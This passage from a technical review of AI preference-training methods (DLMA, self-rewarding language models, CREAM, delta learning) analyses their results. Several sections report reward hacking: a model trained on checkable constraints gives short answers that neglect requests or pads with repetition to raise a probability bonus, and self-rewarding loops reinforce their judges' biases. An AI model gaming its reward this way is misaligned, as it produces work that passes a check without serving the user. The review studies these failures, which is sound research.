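| Llama 2 13B, probability score | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, written verdict | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, written verdict | 87.4% | 85.2% |

On pairs from opposite prompts, the 7B model's probabilities were more accurate than the judgments of a model ten times its size. Some of this accuracy comes from how the pairs were made, because most scores were positive and a positive score only repeats RLCD's label. The size of the score was also informative, since GPT-4 preferred the response from the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with scores from 0 to 10 and in 80% of those with scores above 30 (the rest were losses or ties). The score also tracked GPT-4's preferences when both responses came from the same prompt, where RLCD's method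 provides no label.

On the dataset's original pairs, the score was little better than guessing. A follow-up, *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), had the same limit. It used the two probabilities of each token to set its weight in the DPO loss. With human-labelled pairs and Mistral 7B, Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful text, rated 80.1% of responses safe with these weights and 81.2% with ordinary DPO. With pairs that Llama 2 7B had written itself, the weights raised the share from 49.8% to 68.3%.

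### DLMA's results

The main experiments started from SFT versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues reran RLCD, context distillation and AI feedback on the same models and had GPT-4 rate the responses to 2,000 test prompts per dataset. HH-Harmless and HH-Helpful are the two parts of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that DLMA won, then the percentage it lost.

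| DLMA against | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 7B | 55 / 8 | 58 / 19 | 46 / 15 |
| AI feedback, 7B | 56 / 8 | 59 / 21 | 48 / 14 |
| Context distillation, 7B | 42 / 15 | 51 / 22 | 43 / 18 |
| RLCD, 7B | 43 / 25 | 41 / 27 | 39 / 21 |
| Starting model, 13B | 57 / 8 | 60 / 15 | 52 / 14 |
| AI feedback, 13B | 55 / 11 | 52 / 14 | 47 / 18 |
| Context distillation, 13B | 49 / 16 | 55 / 16 | 46 / 21 |
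| RLCD, 13B | 43 / 24 | 49 / 20 | 41 / 20 |

DLMA won every comparison, but the score accounts for only part of its advantage. On PKU-SafeRLHF at 7B, the full method beat a version without the score by 30% to 17%, with 53% ties. It beat a version that replaced DPO with PPO by more (42% to 15%), and one that sampled both responses from the same prompt by the most (53% to 24%). Since RLCD uses PPO, DLMA's lead over it may come more from the change of algorithm than from the score. However, *TIS-DPO* reports that RLCD did better than DPO on pairs from opposite prompts, with 57.8% safe responses against 49.8%. The two studies used different prompts and tests, so it is still unclear which algorithm suits such pairs better.

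Repeating the whole procedure brought smaller and smaller gains. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the second-round model beat the first by 33% to 23%, and the third beat the second by 21% to 18%.

Liu and colleagues state that DLMA can surpass RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, DLMA won 40% of comparisons against a model trained with PPO on the dataset's human labels and lost 38%. With 2,000 comparisons, its two-point lead has a standard error of about two points, so the result is a tie. DLMA had a clearer lead, 45% to 34%, over a model trained with DPO on the same labels.

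Human labels did better in the later experiments in *TIS-DPO*. Ordinary DPO on Llama 2 7B gave 74.4% safe responses with human-labelled pairs and 49.8% with pairs from opposite prompts. The most effective token weights, which require training two extra models, raised these figures to 96.7% and 81.3%. The experiments did not include DLMA itself, and their test prompts came from collections of harmful requests and attacks on safety training. The results still suggest that the tie with human labels depends on the test.

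### A second run of RLCD

The DLMA experiments include RLCD as a baseline, so they also provide results for that method from a second research group. Besides GPT-4's ratings, Liu and colleagues report scores from Beaver-7B-Cost, a publicly available model that gives less harmful responses lower scores.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, 7B | HH-Harmless, 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, 13B | HH-Harmless, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
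| Starting model | 6.28 | 9.75 | 6.05 | 10.04 |
| AI feedback | 6.12 | 9.39 | 5.13 | 8.32 |
| Context distillation | 3.58 | 5.45 | 0.04 | 4.15 |
| RLCD | 3.32 | 5.04 | −0.14 | 3.89 |
| DLMA | 1.92 | 4.69 | −1.11 | 3.25 |

RLCD clearly reduced harm, while AI feedback from a 7B judge barely helped, as Yang and colleagues had also found. But context distillation, which uses only the positive prompt, achieved 91% of RLCD's reduction at 7B on both datasets, and 96–97% at 13B. The negative prompt, with the reward model and PPO needed to use it, therefore added little. This agrees with the original human ratings for harmlessness at 7B, in which RLCD and context distillation were level.

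GPT-4's ratings provide more support for using the negative prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF at 7B, DLMA's wins exceeded its losses by 27 points against context distillation and by 18 against RLCD, which suggests that RLCD was better than context distillation. Negative responses may also help more with a different training method. DLMA used the same prompts as RLCD and lowered the 7B harm score on PKU-SafeRLHF by 4.36 points, compared with 2.70 for context distillation. However, Liu and colleagues had less reason to tune the baselines than their own method, and a harm score doesn't measure whether a response is useful.

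### Hints instead of opposite prompts

By 2026, researchers were applying the idea to general ability as well as harmlessness. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed opposite prompts with hints written for each question. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a short hint. In an example from the Proposer's instructions, the question asks for a resignation email, and the hint recommends thanking the manager for specific experiences and offering concrete help with the transition. A second model, the Generator, answers once with the hint and once without, and the answer written with the hint becomes the chosen response.

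Both models learn with the help of a quantity called Hint-δ. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, written to question $q$ without the hint $h$, it is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

If a 40-token answer has a log-probability of −50 without the hint and −52 with it, δ is 2/40, or 0.05, which is about average for the Generator's training pairs. The quantity δ is the rejected response's part of the DLMA score, averaged over tokens so that the Proposer can't raise it just by eliciting long answers.

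A high δ means the hint makes the original answer less probable. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the question was hard and the hint supplied something the Generator lacked. But δ doesn't depend on the answer written with the hint, so it can't measure whether that answer is better. For example, a hint to reply in French would also produce a high δ.

The Proposer trains with GRPO to maximise δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The Generator then trains with DPO on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Huang and colleagues give three reasons for choosing low-δ pairs. The answers in these pairs are harder to tell apart, so they should teach finer distinctions. When δ is large, the two answers are probably far apart, and training toward an answer that the model would hardly ever write can be unstable. A large δ may also mean that the hint revealed the solution.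 DLMA, by contrast, enforces its labels most strongly on pairs with high scores.

The evidence for keeping the lower half is weak. Huang and colleagues tested four filters in one round of training on Qwen3-8B-Base. The model averaged 33.95 across seven measures before training, 34.96 after training on the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 on all of them, 34.40 on the middle 60% and 34.04 on the upper half.

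After two rounds, the average had risen to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 7.19% to 12.40%, or about one and a half more problems solved, but its score on the 2024 problems rose only from 10.42% to 11.15%. Llama improved mostly at general conversation. With a large Qwen model as judge, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 24.12% to 27.86%, while that of Qwen3-8B-Base fell slightly. Training needed no judge, and the maths and instruction-following tests used automatic checks, so a judge's biases cannot explain the gains on those tests.

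Huang and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee for a simplified version of G-Zero. The guarantee weakens as the number of mislabelled pairs grows, so it doesn't show that the answers written with hints are better.

### Raw probability as a reward

DLMA computes its scores once, before training, from responses that are already fixed. A policy rewarded for probability during training can learn to write text that is merely predictable. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) trained a model to make each of its responses more probable under the principles that produced it than under other principles. After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained Mistral 7B to the original on 66% of helpfulness prompts and 77% of harmlessness prompts, after a correction for length. They warn of a related problem, that too much optimisation can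 produce gibberish, and they limited the number of early updates to prevent it.

Cross-model entropy scores responses with a second model instead of a second prompt. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. Each token's reward was its log-probability under a separate, frozen verifier model. In their illustration, the tokens of a thoughtful answer average −0.6 and those of an empty one −3.4, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 55% and 3%. Anything that affects a response's probability equally under both prompts cancels out of DLMA's score, but contributes to the reward in cross-model entropy.

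GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the trained models to their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches DPO, based on a 44.0% win rate against a DPO-trained version of the same OLMo model. That is a clear loss on 805 prompts, although the two models did about equally well against a third model (36.2% and 37.6%).

After training with a verifier that had random weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B beat the original model in 55.8% of comparisons. It won 63.0% when the original model was its own verifier and 70.0% when the verifier was a much larger model from Google's Gemma family. About two thirds of the gain over 50% with the Gemma verifier was therefore available without a second model. The rest may come from imitating a stronger model, since Gorbett and Shirazi describe their method as a form of distillation.

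Predictable text can still be false. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. After training, it falsely added that Canberra was the country's largest city and lay on its northern coast.

Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse into repetitive or uniform text, but they trained for only one pass through 5,000 prompts. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) did see such a collapse in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet constraints that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers. When they rewarded only passing these checks, the model gave short answers that often neglected the request, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of their quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 2.16. They then added a bonus for responses that the starting model considered probable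 given the request alone. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and the quality rating fell to 1.91. Averaging the bonus over tokens did not help, because repeated phrases are so predictable that they raise the average.

Yoon and colleagues fixed this by limiting the bonus to a range. The starting model wrote one response with the constraints and one without, and only responses whose probability fell between the probabilities of those two received the bonus. Responses above the range received no reward at all. Quality stayed at 4.01, and the share of responses that met the constraints on a separate benchmark rose from 22.2% to 28.8%.

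## Self-Rewarding Language Models

DLMA computes all of its scores before training, using a fixed model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University instead used one model as both policy and judge, so the judge changes along with the policy. They had the model write responses and score each one, trained it on the resulting preference pairs, then repeated the process with the trained model.

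In standard RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so it can't improve as the policy does. It also learns from human preferences, which may limit how good the policy can become. Yuan and colleagues hoped to avoid both limits with a single model that both generates and judges responses. A prompt can ask a model to judge a response, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging, and give itself better labels in the next round. They expected this effect to level off eventually.

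### One round of the loop

The loop starts from a model already trained with SFT. For each new prompt, the model writes four responses. It then reads each response alongside a list of criteria and awards up to five cumulative points. The first point is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, the third for a useful basic answer, the fourth for a clear and well-organised one, and the fifth for expert quality without superfluous content. The model briefly justifies the score before stating it. Because its scores vary between attempts, each response receives the average of three scores.

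Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh for a week, and the scores are as follows (all of them invented).

| Response | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand the stems in water at room temperature | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| Wrap the leaves in damp paper | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | None |
| Chop the leaves and freeze them in oil | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | None |
| Buy less basil | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | Rejected |

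The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and the two in the middle are discarded. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. Training on all the pairs with DPO produces the next model, which writes and scores the responses for the following round. Alternating between generating new responses and training with DPO is known as iterative DPO. Earlier versions used a fixed, separate reward model.

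The label would be the same if the gap in the example were 0.33 points, the smallest possible with three whole-number scores, instead of 2.67. Small gaps can easily arise by chance. If four responses are equally good and single scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.6, the three-score averages have a standard deviation of 0.35, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest averages is about 0.7 points. The loop would then train the model to prefer one response over another that is equally good.

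### Help from outside the loop

The loop runs without new human labels, but people and other models contributed a good deal to the experiment. Yuan and colleagues first trained the starting model, Llama 2 70B, on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They used only the responses that human raters had ranked highest.

The model also learned from 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, the researchers had an early version of the model score human-written responses, and kept only the judgements that ranked the responses in the same order as human raters had. The judge therefore learned from human preferences through this filter. Without the judging examples, the scores clustered at 4, and two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models still improved on plain SFT, but by much less than those trained with the judging examples.

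Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts by imitating eight examples at a time. It had already been trained on more than a million human preference annotations. Every 200 steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the trained model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and these comparisons helped determine when to stop training.

The wording of the judging prompt also mattered. Before the model was trained on any judging examples, its scores under the five-point list agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Under another prompt, which described five grades of quality and asked the model to pick one, agreement was 26.6%. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because tied scores counted as disagreement.

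### Results on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues count SFT as the first of three iterations, so they trained the model on its own preferences only twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The first column of the table describes a model given SFT without the judging examples.

| Measure | SFT without judging examples | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
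|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean length of those answers, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all categories (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

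The final win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and GPT-4's June 2023 version (15.76%). In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again judged by GPT-4, the second model beat the first 55.5% to 11.7%, and the third beat the second 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer, and saw the same trend.

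Learning from the rejected responses seems to have been essential. In a variant, the researchers added 11,254 responses with perfect scores to the SFT data instead of using DPO. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons against the plain SFT model and lost 30%.

The method did not improve results on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly over the two rounds of DPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and note that the Open Assistant prompts involve little reasoning. Another reason may be that none of the five points in the scoring list specifically requires a correct answer.

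### How much the judge improved

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" claims that, unlike in ordinary AI feedback, the judge improves along with the policy. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 percentage points in all, but 13.6 of these came from the judging examples that had been filtered using human rankings. The two rounds of self-rewarding added 1.7 and 1.3 points. Of the responses to which the judge gave full marks, the share that humans had ranked highest rose from 41.5% after the first iteration to 44.3% after the second, then fell to 43.2% after the third.

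Even the small rise in the judge's accuracy may not carry over to training, where the judge ranks four responses that one model wrote to the same prompt. The test used human-written responses from Open Assistant, which can differ greatly in quality. The model's own responses are probably harder to tell apart, so the judge's accuracy on them may be well below 81.7%.

### Longer answers

The answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rates. As with the reward models trained on RLCD's pairs, a preference for longer answers could affect both the training signal and the final evaluation.

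Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran the method on smaller models in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They also reported AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in response length. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Rounds of self-rewarding | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
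|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose by 12 points, about as much as for Llama 2 70B. The length-controlled rate rose by 3 points in the first round, then lost most of that gain over the next two. For a weaker version of Mistral 7B, the length-controlled rate went from 10.65% to 10.74% over three rounds. These results don't prove that the 70B model's gains were due to length, since a larger model may be a much better judge. But Yuan and colleagues did not report a length-controlled rate, and in the rerun the ordinary rate was misleading.

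### How a judge's errors can reinforce themselves

A fixed judge with a bias pushes the policy in one direction, and its bias stays the same. In the self-rewarding loop, training also changes the judge and can strengthen the bias. A known example is self-preference bias, the tendency of a language model to overrate its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study first released in October 2024, measured it on human-labelled pairs in which the judge had written one of the two responses:

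$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{humans pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{humans pick other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other response. The difference is a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three weaker models had slightly negative scores.

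The measure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs, so occasional human mistakes would make up a large part of the remaining 12%. If people chose wrongly in 5% of all pairs, a judge that always recognised the better response would still have a measured bias of about 0.37.

To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues also measured the perplexity of each response, which is low when the text is predictable to a model. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written them. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and that a model's own text is the most familiar to it. They couldn't check this for GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

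This explanation matters for self-rewarding models because the judge wrote all four candidates. A general preference for its own text would raise all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but a preference for familiar text would favour the most predictable candidate. DPO would then make such text more probable, and so even more familiar to the same model when it judges the next round.

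Choosing the best of several responses can also make a rare flaw more common. Suppose 5% of responses end with a needless summary, and a summary raises the judge's score enough to decide the ranking. With four responses per prompt, about 19% of prompts will have at least one response with a summary, and such a response will nearly always be chosen. The next model will write more summaries and may score them higher when it judges.

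*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-rewarding loops "hack their own judges". It ranks training signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. It argues that the strength of the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated follows roughly the same order.

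### Consistency between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to limit the damage by comparing the judge's rankings with those of its earlier version. They reasoned that when two responses are about equally good, their ranking depends largely on chance and may change from one round to the next, so training should rely less on rankings that change.

Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, were poor at writing scores, so they used the reward implied by DPO instead. This reward measures how much more probable a response is under the current model than under the starting model. The feedback is very direct because each round favours the responses whose probability has already risen most.

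CREAM samples five responses per prompt and ranks them twice, with the current model and with the previous one. Five responses form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of eight of these, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. The method averages this figure over all prompts to get a single value $C$, and then trains on each pair in both directions:

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_{\text{best}}, y_{\text{worst}}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_{\text{worst}}, y_{\text{best}})$$

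The first response in each bracket is treated as chosen. This has the same effect as the soft labels in Constitutional AI, with $C$ as the label.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on five sets of questions with known answers, four on science and common sense and one on maths. Some of the training prompts came from the same sets. The table gives average accuracy after SFT and after two further rounds with each source of labels.

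| Source of labels | Llama 3 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 80.24% | 49.35% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71% | 40.08% |
| Self-rewarding with a hand-picked value of $C$ | 81.29% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 83.37% | 50.51% |
| Separate reward model, with access to the correct answers | 82.12% | 59.35% |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama 2 much worse and barely changed Llama 3. Using a separate reward model in an otherwise similar loop raised Llama 2's accuracy by 10 points, so the main problem was the model's own labels.

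CREAM prevented the collapse, but on Llama 2 a hand-picked value did nearly as well as the measured one, so most of the protection came from softening the labels rather than from measuring how much to soften them. Because $C$ is an average over all prompts, CREAM also softens every label in a round equally, including those on which the two models agree completely, so it can't fully serve its original purpose.

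With CREAM, the consistency between successive models' rankings rose from 0.73 to 0.92 on Llama 3. Under plain self-rewarding, the figures were 0.39 and 0.46, while random rankings would give 0.5. High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent. Even with CREAM, the judge ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

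### Agreement between two internal judges

A model trained with DPO can judge responses by the scores it writes or by the rewards its probabilities imply. Zhou and colleagues found that, under ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on 50–52% of new pairs, about as often as they would by chance. At least one of them must therefore have been a poor guide to quality.

In their remedy, both judges assess every pair during training, and DPO uses only the pairs on which they agree. An additional loss pulls the two judges' predictions together whenever either is at least 70% confident. The researchers also penalised length and averaged the written judge's preferences over two prompts and both orders of the responses.

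On Mistral 7B, three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.81% to 24.92%, compared with 15.91% for a loop that used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the remedy raised the rate from 22.06% to 35.02%. Accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so the gains were again in answering general requests.

It is harder to say which part of the remedy was responsible. Zhou and colleagues reran the last round, removing a different component each time. The final rate was 22.43% without selecting agreed pairs and 22.69% without the additional loss. Removing any other part lowered the rate by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Every version still improved considerably on the previous round's 18.49%, and no run removed both parts that enforce agreement.

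On RewardBench, a test of reward models, labels were more accurate when the two judges agreed than when either judged alone. Under the plain method, the weaker Mistral model's written judge was right about 50% of the time, which helps explain why that model had gained so little. Because the two judges are the same network, they probably share some errors, and agreement can't remove those.

### Judging single steps

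For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had the model compare single steps of a solution instead of scoring whole answers. In a check using GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when comparing steps, but only 32% when scoring whole solutions.

At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The step with the most wins becomes the chosen response, and the step with the fewest becomes the rejected response. The solution then continues from the chosen step. If all six have the same number of wins, the method discards the previous step and tries again from there. DPO trains on the pairs of chosen and rejected steps, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

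This version relied even more on outside data and models. The researchers trained a separate model on PRM800K, a large dataset of human labels for steps in maths solutions, and used it to pick good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote judgements of these pairs, of which 4,167 became training examples. The researchers also used o1 to divide 28,889 existing solutions into steps.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests. The base models are from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and each method ran for three rounds after SFT.

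| Model | Method | Before SFT | After SFT | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole answers | 36.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B | Single steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B | Whole answers | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B | Single steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Judging steps worked better at both sizes, but SFT on the outside data produced most of the total gain. The 72B result is also fragile, because about four fifths of its improvement after SFT came from the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the model solved eight more of the 70 problems combined. The 7B model's gain is more convincing because it includes a rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH, a much larger test.

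The models' judging did not improve over the rounds of training, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped it would. On 500 held-out comparisons of steps, the 7B model was right 92.8% of the time after SFT and 92.2% after the last round. The 72B model scored 95.6% both times. Good judging examples at the start evidently enabled the models to produce labels they could learn from, even without this improvement.

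### What the 2026 guarantee covers

Two years after the original work, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved a mathematical guarantee for a loop of this kind. Their model does not write scores. Its reward for a response is the log-probability that it already gives to that response:

$$r_t(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

They defend this choice by citing experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The effect on the policy follows from the result behind DPO, that the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With this reward, the factor is $\pi_t^{1/\beta}$, which gives

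$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose only two responses are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that $\beta = 1$. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The first response's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is the better response.

The theorem limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own most probable response. Let $q_T(x)$ be the probability of that response to prompt $x$ after $T$ rounds. Then with high probability

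$$P_x\big[q_T(x) \le 1 - \delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the required level of confidence, $n$ is the number of pairs per round, and $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number $\kappa_0$ measures how uncertain the starting model is, and equals 100 if the model gives its most likely response a probability of 1% on every prompt. The lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt is $c$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy.

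Fu and colleagues emphasise that $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They take this to mean that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, whereas a single round can fail. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, $B_T$ falls from 10 in the first round to 0.9 in the third.

However, $A$ is also 10 and doesn't shrink. In general, $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, because the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also say that their result fits the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where they see early gains followed by a plateau. But the win rates in those experiments rose by 5.4 points and then by 5.1, so they show little sign of a plateau.

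More importantly, the theorem is about the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers, and would hold equally well for a model that became certain of wrong answers. It covers neither the loop with written scores nor CREAM's reward, which subtracts the starting model's log-probability. The setting it covers more closely resembles Self-Rewarded Training, where rewarding majority answers also favours whatever the model already tends to produce.

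### Self-grading in current models

Outsiders can't easily tell how widely developers use self-rewarding in the models they release. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what the laboratories publish, so the most advanced work is largely hidden. Anthropic has said that Claude ranks possible responses for training, but the version doing the ranking may be different from the one being trained, so we can't conclude that a model grades itself during its own training.

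*SIGMA* (October 2026) describes a method in which one model writes responses and judges them against both a rubric and a Model Spec. Yuan and colleagues' judge gave one overall score, but this method calls the model separately for each rubric item and tells it to ignore every other quality of the response. The rubric reward is the share of items that the response satisfies.

The judge sees the prompt and the response but not the reasoning that led to the response, so the policy can't use that reasoning to sway the judgement. Judging each item in a separate call also keeps a favourable judgement of one from influencing the next. However, the same model makes all the judgements and may bring the same bias to each, so they aren't independent in the sense that matters most for self-rewarding.

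## Delta learning from two weak models

A self-rewarding model has to judge its own responses, and it may judge them badly. Delta learning needs no judge because it has two models of different sizes answer the same prompt and counts the larger model's response as the better one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, July 2025) proposed the method and claimed that a model can improve by training on such pairs even when both responses are worse than what it would write itself.

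The hypothesis is that, for some natural preference pairs, preference training takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than the model's own and SFT on it therefore harms the model or at best does nothing. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs written by many models. Geng and colleagues removed every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

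### Two controlled experiments

Geng and colleagues first defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, so that they could control it exactly. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
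| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model toward three headings. DPO pushed it far past three because its loss doesn't set three as a target. This was a great success by the chosen definition of quality, but the trained model made nearly every word a heading. Preference training can thus amplify a consistent difference well beyond the point where it is useful.

The other experiment used real differences in quality. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 50,000 pairs in which its own response was chosen and that of a 3B model from the same family was rejected, so no chosen response was better than its own. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that it depended on which response was preferred.

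### The recipe and the Tülu 3 comparison

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For its preference data, the developers collected responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the responses and scores with pairs in which one small model always wrote the chosen response and the next smaller model in its family always wrote the rejected one. This gave 264,806 pairs. With a 3B model as the larger of the two, writing the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

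The table compares the results of DPO on each dataset. The averages cover 11 benchmarks, and GSM8K is the test of school maths problems.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after training | Chosen model's own GSM8K score | Tülu's GSM8K score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
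| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The best of the weak-model datasets beat the original by 0.4 points, effectively a tie. Most of the difference comes from AlpacaEval (36.1 against 32.8).

That dataset is also strong in at least one area. Qwen 2.5 3B matched Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average but scored 63.1 on MATH, a test of competition problems, where Tülu scored 31.2. The Llama pairs fit the hypothesis better, since they raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 5.5 points even though the chosen model was slightly worse than Tülu on that test. The strictest case is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored almost 10 points below Tülu on GSM8K and still produced a gain of 3.8 points.

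SFT on the chosen responses helped only when a model stronger than Tülu had written them. Even SFT on responses from the 72B Qwen model improved Tülu less than DPO did with chosen responses from the 3B model. However, Tülu had already been trained with SFT on responses from strong models, so it probably had less to gain from more SFT.

Labels based on model size were fairly accurate. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them, and using GPT-4o's own labels instead gave an average of 62.9, which was no better. The recipe also worked with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the recipe and 54.8 with the original preference data.

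### How large the gap should be

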